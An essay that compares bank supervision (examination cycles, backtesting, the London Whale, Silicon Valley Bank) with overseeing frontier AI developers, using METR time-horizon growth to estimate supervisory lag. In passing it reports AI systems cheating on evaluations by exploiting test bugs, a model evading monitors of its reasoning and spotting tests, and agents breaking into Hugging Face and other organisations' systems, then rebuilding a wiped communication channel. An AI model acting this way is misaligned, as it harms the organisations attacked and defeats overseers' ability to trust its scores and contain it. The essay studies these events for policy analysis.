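# Supervising a regulated technology that improves faster than its supervisors

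## How bank supervision works and what it takes for granted

Several writers and some heads of AI companies want governments to oversee the developers of the most capable AI systems roughly as they oversee banks, through outsiders who examine the firm repeatedly or work inside it all year. Their model is prudential supervision, in which officials continually check whether a financial firm operates safely and soundly. This is separate from writing the rules the firm must follow.

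Three federal agencies do most of the bank supervision in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and shares supervision of state-chartered banks with the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The American system is convenient to study because Congress has set the interval between examinations by statute and the OCC publishes its examiners' handbook.

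### Supervision, rules and audit

A rule applies to every bank of a given kind and sets out in advance what each must do, such as how much capital (owners' money that can absorb losses) it must hold. A supervisor deals with one bank at a time and can object to a practice that no rule mentions. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the law professor and former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo traces the need for supervision to a problem of measurement. Nobody can directly measure the risk that a bank will fail, as an environmental regulator can measure what leaves a chimney, so the rules set requirements for stand-ins such as capital and liquidity (cash and assets that the bank can sell quickly). Because balance sheets are opaque and some lines of business grow fast, a bank can meet these requirements while its real risk climbs. Supervisors, who see the bank's internal information,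 are supposed to notice when this happens.

Bank supervisors have a great deal of discretion and no agreed target. Congress has never specified how safe a bank should be, and a bank that took no risk would make no loans. Tarullo asks what "supervisory failure" can mean for the three sizeable banks that collapsed in the spring of 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank, if they had mostly complied with the rules. He answers that supervisors should hold banks to the balance between lending and risk that is already built into the capital and liquidity rules. A supervisor of AI developers would have far fewer rules of that kind to rely on.

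Supervisors' powers grew slowly. After 1863 the OCC could close a national bank that broke statutory requirements, but closure was so drastic that the OCC often held back. It relied on an implicit threat to influence banks that were merely imprudent. Congress let supervisors order banks to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and fine them in 1978. Most of what supervisors tell banks still isn't legally binding, though according to Tarullo it usually changes what the banks do.

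Audit is narrower than supervision. An independent accountant, whom the bank hires, checks whether the bank's financial statements fairly describe a period that has ended. Under the U.S. Code's *Early identification of needed improvements in financial management*, a bank's annual report to its supervisors includes information from such an accountant. An auditor can properly approve a reckless bank's accounts if they describe the recklessness accurately, but a supervisor who sees the same accounts should ask the bank to change course.

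### The examination cycle

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the responsible federal agency must conduct a full-scope, on-site examination of every insured bank at least once in each 12-month period, though a state examination can replace the federal one in alternate periods. The examination cycle, the interval between a supervisor's full reviews of a firm, extends to 18 months for smaller banks that have ample capital and good ratings, are under no formal enforcement order, and have not changed hands in the past year.

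Congress recently doubled the size limit for the 18-month examination cycle, from $3 billion to $6 billion in total assets. The agencies wrote the change into their regulations in September 2026 and said they would keep monitoring these banks remotely between examinations (Federal Reserve, *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*, 2026). They estimate that up to 188 more banks may qualify (Sanneh, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*, 2026).

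These intervals are maximums, and supervisors may return sooner, for instance when a bank's condition or risk profile worsens, according to the OCC's central handbook for examiners, *Bank Supervision Process* (2018). The law firm Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve keeps the same freedom under the new threshold. The OCC supervises newly opened banks more closely, making an interim visit within their first six months and treating them as new for at least three years. Examiners review companies that provide services to banks, including technology suppliers, every 24, 36 or 48 months, according to a priority ranking, with at least one interim review in between. Technology suppliers are perhaps the firms in this system most similar to AI developers, yet they have the longest intervals between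 full reviews.

Examiners supervise the largest banks year-round rather than in an annual visit. The OCC assigns a full-time examiner-in-charge to every midsize and large bank (in general, those with more than $10 billion in assets) and full-time teams to the biggest and most complex. A government examiner assigned full time to one large bank is called a resident examiner. The teams usually meet the statutory examination requirement by combining several narrower "target" examinations, each on a single product, function or risk. They can revise a bank's rating in the meantime if their ongoing work gives them reason to.

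For a bank of this size, the 12 months are closer to a reporting period than to a gap in supervision. The few companies at the frontier of AI would presumably be supervised in a similar way, so the objection that AI moves too fast for one annual visit applies only to a weak version of the proposal.

### The steps of an examination

The examiner in charge plans an examination from a supervisory strategy that the OCC has approved for the bank, and must get new approval, with written reasons, to change the planned work materially. The team then sends the bank a request for information. Federal law gives OCC examiners prompt and unrestricted access to a bank's officers, employees, books and records. Michael Hsu, the OCC's Acting Comptroller from 2021 to 2025, writes in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that examiners go back and forth with the bank over what it has provided and what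 the material means, then draft and redraft their reports.

During the fieldwork, examiners interview managers and test records. The OCC's *Examinations Overview* lists three main areas of attention: the competence of management, the quality of the bank's assets (principally its loans) and compliance with banking regulations. Generalists usually cover information technology at community banks, while specialists cover it at more complex ones. The team then rates the bank on the CAMELS scale, which stands for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. It grades each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

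The bank receives the conclusions in a report of examination or, after a target examination, usually in a supervisory letter. The finding that carries most weight short of a formal enforcement action is the "matter requiring attention", a deficiency that the bank must correct. The OCC and the FDIC narrowed its use in August 2026. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may issue one in two situations:

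- the bank has violated a banking or banking-related law or regulation;
- a practice is contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

For lesser weaknesses, examiners may offer an informal "supervisory observation", which the bank need not act on. The rule takes effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). After the findings, the examiner in charge checks the bank's corrections and can recommend stronger action if they fall short.

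Hsu estimates that an examination takes a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) gives longer figures because it covers the whole process. Scoping alone can take a couple of months, and planning, examination and the drafting of any enforcement action can together take up to two years. Supervisors may then need months or years more to close a finding. However, PwC was arguing for lighter examinations, with sound banks leading much of their own review, so its two years is probably the slow end of the range.

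### What a frontier developer does between releases

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. The public sees its releases, but most of the work happens between them. Staff train a new model on a very large amount of data, shape its behaviour with further training, test it and build safeguards around it. They also start using it themselves, often well before customers can.

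Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list the sensitive internal uses, which include AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. They cite Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was widely used internally during the later stages of its own development, and OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Developers can therefore use a model to work on its successor before a release gives outsiders occasion to examine the first model.

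Capability here means what an AI system can do when used skillfully, as distinct from what its developer deploys it to do or the harm it causes. In a capability evaluation, evaluators try to measure this by giving the model tasks, often with tools such as a programming environment, and scoring the results against known answers, automatic tests or the performance of human experts. Charnock and colleagues mention two evaluations that developers now routinely report at release: RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems.

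A model's score depends partly on the evaluators' effort. Giving a model more computation when it runs can greatly improve its results, so a low score does not prove that it lacks an ability. Evaluations with long, many-step tasks are also expensive and hard to run reliably. Even so, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report scores at each major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, already requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both intervals are about a quarter of the standard interval for banks.

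### The four assumptions

The argument against applying bank supervision to AI is that the method depends on four assumptions: that risk changes little between examinations, that examiners can understand what they examine, that the categories and yardsticks stay valid, and that supervisors can act on a finding before it is out of date. Later sections test each assumption, and even banking does not always meet them. Different failures also call for different remedies, since more frequent examinations help when risk changes too quickly but not when examiners cannot interpret the results.

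The examination cycle is based on the expectation that banks change slowly. Small banks with good ratings and settled ownership may go 18 months between examinations. New banks and banks under new owners may not, presumably because their last examination is a poorer guide to their current condition. Hsu criticises annual planning but grants that it worked reasonably well while banking "did not change all that much". A frontier developer resembles a bank that is always new, since it may train a model, use it internally and replace it between two annual reviews. Banking is only relatively stable, however, and Tarullo gives fast growth in certain bank products as one reason for having supervisors. Supervisors can examine a bank early if they notice such rapid change. Banks' quarterly financial reports help them do so, and the 90-day report that Charnock and colleagues propose would be a rough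 equivalent for AI developers.

Bank supervision explicitly requires examiners to understand the banks they examine. The OCC lists, as one mark of good supervision, that examiners have "the knowledge and skills to accurately evaluate banks' conditions", and only those who have passed its certification examination may lead a review unsupervised and sign the report. A common certificate makes sense because loans are much alike from bank to bank, and an examiner can retrace a loan officer's reasoning about the borrower's income and collateral. Nobody can yet retrace a trained model's workings in that way. Its developers learn what it can do largely by testing it, and in some fields the person grading the test may be less expert than the model. Unrestricted access to records does not give supervisors the understanding they lack. Even in banking, how well examiners understand large banks is in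 dispute, and Tarullo lists expertise among the problems that incremental reform will not solve.

Another difficulty is that even an expert examiner needs stable standards to measure against. The phrase "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" presupposes that an industry has had time to agree on some. Under the same test, an examiner who found a new kind of danger at an AI company would first have to show a departure from accepted practice, in a field where much practice is unsettled. AI benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Charnock and colleagues note that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro may be close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A capital ratio has no such ceiling, though it can mislead in other ways, as the bank failures of 2023 suggest. The categories of bank risk can change too.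 The OCC removed reputation risk from its list of eight in March 2025 because of a change in policy, not in banking.

The remaining assumption is that a finding will still apply when the bank receives it. The OCC wants banks to correct deficiencies before they affect the bank's condition, and this is often feasible with a loan book. A five-year loan made on poor terms is still on the books when the report arrives, and the habits that produced it have usually not changed. Even in banking there can be little time to spare, since according to PwC some findings reach the bank many months after the examination.

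Some findings about an AI company would go out of date faster than others. By the time supervisors report that a particular trick defeats one model's safeguards, the company may have replaced that model. A finding that too few people review changes to the training process could stay accurate through several generations of models. Bank supervisors have long made findings of this more durable kind, about management and controls. But the OCC now wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation, so American bank examiners now have less encouragement to make the kind of finding that would probably stay accurate longest at an AI company.

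## How far a technology moves between two examinations

A supervisor's finding goes out of date if the company changes faster than the supervisor responds. Supervisory lag is the time from a change in the supervised system to an effective supervisory response. It consists of the time supervisors take to detect the change, understand what it means, decide what to do, and act. If a bank starts a risky line of business a week after its examiners leave, they may not see it until nearly a year later. They may then need weeks to judge how serious it is and argue with the bank over the remedy for months, while the business keeps growing.

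*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control over AI as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse the decision. Under this definition, the ability counts only while stepping in can still change the outcome. The paper also calls for developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it.

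Suppose supervisors review a company every T months. A change made just after a review goes unexamined for T months, and one made at a random time goes unexamined for T/2 months on average. Supervisors then need more months to understand the change, decide what to do and act. More frequent reviews reduce T but don't shorten these later steps.

### Growth between reviews

How much the wait matters depends on how fast the technology moves. If some measure of it doubles every d months, then between two reviews it grows by a factor of

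2^(T/d)

where T/d is the number of doublings that fit into the interval.

The measure people use most often in this kind of calculation is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. After enlarging its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series but only 89 days since 2024.

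The table applies the formula to these doubling times. Each entry shows how many times longer the horizon would be at the second review than at the first.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 23 | 71 |

The 12- and 18-month rows match the two examination cycles for American banks. Over the 24-month minimum for banks' technology suppliers, a horizon that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold. To keep the horizon from more than doubling between reviews, supervisors would have to return at least every d months, or roughly three times a year on the middle estimate.

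The result is sensitive to the doubling time, d. Halving d squares the growth factor, which is why the estimates differ widely in the bottom row but only slightly in the top one. Even so, the doubling time is the more robust part of METR's work. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the doubling time is four months, a 10% error in either direction would change the annual growth factor from 8 to about 6.6 or 10. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

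### How METR builds the measure

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the method, which uses well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the answer is right. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. It relies on estimates for the rest.

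It then runs the AI model six times on each task, with tools and a limit on computation. Staff look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating and rescore them. Finally METR fits a curve for the probability that the model succeeds on a task of length t. In its simplest form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

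The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human testers start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might finish sooner.

A 50% horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

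### The latest values

METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, twice its estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes a METR researcher calling the measurement "extremely noisy". With an interval this wide, nobody can tell how much of the jump was real.

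To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually doesn't. Its original tasks ranged in length from one second to 16 hours. Once a model solves many of the longest tasks, very different curves fit the results about equally well. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

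In June, METR (2026) ran into a different problem when it began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. By the middle of the year, then, one leading model was too capable for METR's tasks, and another's score depended on a judgement about what counts as solving them.

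METR has since extended the measure in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were, however, graded "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A supervisor who wanted to track judgement as well as coding could use grades like these but would not have a doubling time.

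The absolute values are uncertain even below 16 hours. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting the humans' failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The formula requires only the doubling time, so a supervisor who is quite wrong about where the frontier is can still have a reasonable estimate of how far it moves in a year.

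### Benchmarks and real work

Critics object, more basically, that the tasks are unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR itself acknowledges: a program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or become dangerous.

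In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's benchmark with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI systems there handle much shorter tasks than METR's trend would suggest, and that the gap is widening. The data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support the first finding. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. GPT-5 had already reached roughly that level on METR's tasks in August 2025. Part of the gap is probably due to measuring tasks by how long a person takes, since a researcher may get more done in two hours on a familiar project than a newcomer would.

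The same data are less comforting about the rate of change. The figure was 23% in March, so it doubled in seven months. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article. Naam also calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. If he is right, the seven-month column of the table may be a better guide to real work than the 89-day one. An examiner who visited in March and returned a year later would still have missed a large change.

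### A measure that rises in a straight line

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the same Russian article, and by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 in OpenAI's own version of the index. At a constant 14 points a year, the leading score would rise by 3.5 points between quarterly reviews, 14 between annual reviews and 21 between 18-month reviews.

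The index's steady rise and the eightfold growth in the table can describe the same progress, though the index can make it look much slower. A steady rise on one scale can match repeated doubling on another, just as each step up the earthquake magnitude scale multiplies the shaking by the same factor. If the horizon doubles three times a year while the index gains 14 points, each doubling corresponds to a little under 5 points.

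Neither scale has a natural unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An eightfold increase in the horizon can likewise be a large or a modest advance, depending on where it starts.

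The median model to lead the index has stayed on top for about seven weeks, so an annual report on whichever model led at the time would usually describe one that others had since overtaken. The supervisor of any one developer would see fewer changes, because the lead can pass between companies.

The constant slope may not hold inside every company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They found that the company's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Overall, METR estimated that the pace had doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks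 and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

If a speed-up of that size carried over to the time horizon, it would halve d, and a yearly factor of 8 would become 64. METR has not claimed this. If d kept shrinking, each review on a fixed schedule would cover more change than the last. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* makes the related argument that when each model helps developers build the next one sooner, they have less time to verify a model before it starts that work. This assumes that checking does not speed up as well.

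METR's assessment of Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by about half in that time. Anthropic was also training new models during the review. The Indian Express lists three unreleased ones whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so two of the three were probably completed while METR was there.

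### Why neither measures danger

METR does not automatically judge a model riskier because its horizon is longer. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, longer than GPT-5's, but still called the model a low-risk increment for the two threats it was considering: automated AI research, and models that copy themselves and operate outside human control. It based this partly on the absence of important changes in what the model could access, how OpenAI had built it and what its training rewarded.

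Risk can also change when these scores do not. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, reviews OpenAI's safety document for two models it released in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A supervisor would want to know about both changes, but neither would show up in a time horizon or an index of benchmark scores.

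Harm depends on which particular jobs a model can do, so risk does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete. Before a model can do a given dangerous job, the risk from that job may be small however fast the horizon is doubling. Once the model does the job reliably, a longer horizon adds little to that risk, though it may allow the model to do other jobs. Developers' thresholds reflect this. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its "High" level for AI self-improvement but left GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, below that level. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tracks cyber ability separately.

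The 50% success rate is another reason for caution. A worker who fails half the time would be nearly useless to an employer, but an attacker may need only one success. Five independent attempts at even odds would give a 97% chance of at least one success. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that attempts are far from independent, so repetition would help mainly on the third of tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

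Supervisors can still use these measures as a warning that an old risk assessment may no longer apply. The measures can help them decide when to examine the technology again, but examiners then have to find out separately what has become more dangerous.

### What frequent observation can shorten

Suppose a supervisor takes six months to understand a change, decide on a response and act, which would be quick by the standards of some bank examinations. Under annual reviews, the worst-case lag is 18 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 23 in that time. Quarterly reviews cut the lag to nine months and the growth to a factor of 4.8. Continuous observation still leaves a lag of six months and growth by a factor of 2.8, which no schedule of visits can reduce further.

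In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Observation was not the slow part of the incident. The May entry below comes from a UN scientific panel's brief, as Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise it. The July dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage, and the last entry comes from Axios (August 2026).

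- **May:** OpenAI engineers notice some unauthorised network traffic.
- **11–13 July:** The agents attack Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
- **18 August:** OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

OpenAI's engineers saw the traffic in May, but staff understood its wider significance only during an audit in July, one to three months later. They had full access to the systems, which their own company had built. A government examiner who visited every quarter, or even every day, could have seen the same traffic and not understood it either. An outsider might have asked more awkward questions about it, but the timeline can't show whether that would have happened.

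The response also took more than one attempt. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using to communicate and wiped their messages, but the agents set up a replacement within days of the tests restarting. By definition, supervisory lag lasts until there is an effective response, so the first clean-up did not end it.

Closer observation would have helped more at Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A routine search of those records could have found the incidents earlier.

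## When bank supervisors were outrun: internal models, the London Whale and Silicon Valley Bank

A bank's risks can change quickly. JPMorgan Chase tripled the trading portfolio behind the London Whale losses in three months. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years, and its depositors later tried to withdraw most of their money in two days. Official inquiries into both episodes examined what the supervisors had done, so these inquiries are probably the best evidence of how bank supervision copes with rapid change.

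They also show that supervision can fail at different points. Supervisors may miss a danger, see it without grasping how serious it is, or understand it and still not act.

### Checking a bank's model by its results

A bank that trades securities must hold capital against possible trading losses, which requires an estimate of how large those losses could be. When regulators proposed a standard formula in the early 1990s, many banks replied that their own models were far more accurate and that running two systems would be wasteful, according to a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, studied the banks' models in 1994, found the results reassuring, and let banks use them from 1996. American regulators went further in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), which required every bank with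 significant trading exposure to measure that risk with its own model.

These models estimate value at risk, the loss that a bank's positions should not exceed over a given period at a stated level of confidence. If a bank's one-day value at risk at 99% confidence is $50 million, it should lose more than $50 million on only about one trading day in a hundred. Banks had to hold capital of at least three times the ten-day version of this figure, so they saved money if their models produced low numbers.

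Supervisors needed a check that did not depend on following every step of every bank's model. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) (the committee then used the older spelling) had them look at results. Each quarter, the bank counts the days in the past year, about 250 trading days, on which it lost more than the model's figure. These days are called exceptions. A sound 99% model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 of them on average, but the number varies by chance. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

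P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The committee used these probabilities to set three zones:

- **Green (0 to 4 exceptions):** the supervisor normally does nothing.
- **Yellow (5 to 9):** the multiplier of three rises to between 3.4 and 3.85, unless the bank can show that its model is sound.
- **Red (10 or more):** the multiplier rises to four, and the supervisor investigates.

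A sound model leaves the green zone by bad luck 10.8% of the time and reaches the red zone about three times in 10,000. The test is much worse at catching bad models. A model that covers only 98% of days, and so fails twice as often as it should, still lands in the green zone 44% of the time. The committee acknowledged that no cut-off would reliably pass sound models and fail unsound ones, but it preferred an imperfect test with penalties to supervisors' judgement alone.

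### Why the test transfers poorly to AI

Backtesting requires a result every day and a model that stays the same long enough for the results to accumulate. Even in 1996 the committee worried that what it was testing would change during the test. Capital requirements depended on possible losses over ten days, but the committee based the test on one-day losses because a big trading bank can change its positions substantially in ten days. It also urged banks to calculate what they would have gained or lost each day if they had not traded.

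An AI developer may replace a system within months. If it does so after 60 working days, and a supervisor applies the committee's rule for setting the green zone to that shorter period, the zone allows at most one exception. The table compares how often sound and unsound models would stay in the green zone.

| Share of days the model really covers | Chance of green after 250 days | Chance of green after 60 days |
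|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 89% | 88% |
| 98% | 44% | 66% |
| 97% | 13% | 46% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19% |

A 60-day test passes almost half of the models that fail three times as often as they should. The supervisor could pool results from successive models, but only by assuming that the new model fails in the same way and about as often as the old one, which is what the supervisor is trying to find out.

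Rarer failures are even harder to test for. Suppose the standard were 99.9% rather than 99%. A sound system would have no exceptions in 250 days 78% of the time, and a system that failed twice as often would have none 61% of the time. A clean year would therefore be very weak evidence of safety. The worst failures feared from AI, such as serious help with a biological weapon, would presumably be rarer than one day in a thousand, and society could not accept waiting for enough of them to fill a sample.

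For common failures, however, AI developers have far more data than banks do. A popular system handles a huge number of requests a day, so a developer could quickly estimate how often users get past its safeguards. But these failures are not independent, since one trick posted online can defeat the safeguards for thousands of users at once. Someone also has to notice each failure, whereas a trading loss appears in the accounts by the end of the day. Backtesting could still be useful for frequent and visible failures, but it would provide little evidence about the dangers that most concern proponents of AI supervision.

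### What 2008 did to the models

The Basel Committee warned in 1996 that no value-at-risk model is immune to a sudden change in how markets behave, because all such models rely on past prices. Markets changed this way in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. When the committee revised its rules in 2009, it acknowledged that most banks' trading losses in the crisis had been much larger than the minimum capital the old rules required.

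Value at risk gives the loss that a bank can expect to exceed on one day in a hundred, but it also doesn't show how much larger the loss on that day could be. A bank can therefore pass the backtest for years with a position that earns a little almost every day and very occasionally loses a huge amount.

Other capital rules failed in the crisis too. Tarullo cites top-rated mortgage securities that specialised insurers had guaranteed. The rules gave these securities very low risk weights, the percentages that determine how much capital a bank must hold against each asset. When house prices fell, borrowers defaulted on the mortgages and some of the insurers could not pay. The rating and the guarantee both depended on the housing market, although they had looked like separate protections.

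In 2013 the Basel Committee published studies of how much the results of banks' own models differed. It asked 15 large banks to calculate capital for identical hypothetical trading portfolios, and on the most diversified one the highest result was more than twice the lowest. Some of the variation arose because supervisors had imposed different multipliers. A companion study of loans found that most of the variation reflected real differences in what the banks held, but differences in practice could still move a bank's capital ratio by up to two percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10%. Supervisors had approved these models one bank at a time, and the differences became clear only when many banks worked on the same portfolio. A supervisor of AI developers could use this method fairly cheaply by having several companies run their own safety evaluations on the same model.

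The Basle Committee has since replaced the 1996 standard with rules that use the average loss on the worst days instead of a single cut-off, and that calibrate the models to a period of market stress. These changes address part of what went wrong in 2008. But banks still estimate the averages from past market data, so the estimates could be wrong again in a new kind of crisis.

### The London Whale

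The backtest assumes the bank keeps the same model for a year. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, changed the model for one of its offices while that office was over its risk limit. The figures below come mostly from *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the 2013 report of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. During the first quarter of 2012, traders in London expanded this portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value. Their positions were so large that traders at other firms nicknamed one of the London traders the London Whale. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on the portfolio.

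In mid-January the portfolio pushed the office's value at risk over its limit, and for four days the whole bank's value at risk was over its limit too. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model for the office, and the office's value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the traders had not reduced their positions and kept adding to them for weeks.

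JPMorgan's inquiry later found errors in the new model, which staff ran partly by copying figures between spreadsheets. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. This halved each result and made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

The bank used the model for roughly 70 trading days, so a 250-day backtest would mostly have measured the old model. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

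The OCC had about 65 resident examiners at JPMorgan, but the Senate inquiry found that its oversight failed partly because it did not know enough about the portfolio. The bank had not plainly told the OCC about the portfolio when creating or expanding it, and in early 2012 it left out performance data it normally supplied. The OCC did not press for the missing data.

But the OCC also had several warnings. The bank's regular risk reports showed its investment office breaking its limits. Counting lower-level warning thresholds, the office did so more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. The bank also told the OCC in January that a new model would sharply cut the office's value at risk. Examiners had an obvious reason to ask why measured risk had suddenly halved just after a breach, but the inquiry found that they asked no questions. The OCC did inquire when newspapers reported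 the trades in April, but at first it accepted the bank's reassurances.

The London Whale is therefore mainly a case of supervisors who did not understand what they were seeing, made worse by a bank that hid things. The episode, from the January breach to the public announcement of losses in May, fell between two annual examinations, but a shorter examination cycle would have changed little because the OCC already had staff at the bank all year. The most useful lesson for AI supervision is probably that a developer that revises its own safety test can make a danger seem to shrink, so a supervisor should want the old and new tests run side by side for a while. JPMorgan could have done this at little cost when it changed its value-at-risk model.

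### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology companies and held their deposits. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when regulators closed it on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a critical review of its own supervision of the bank.

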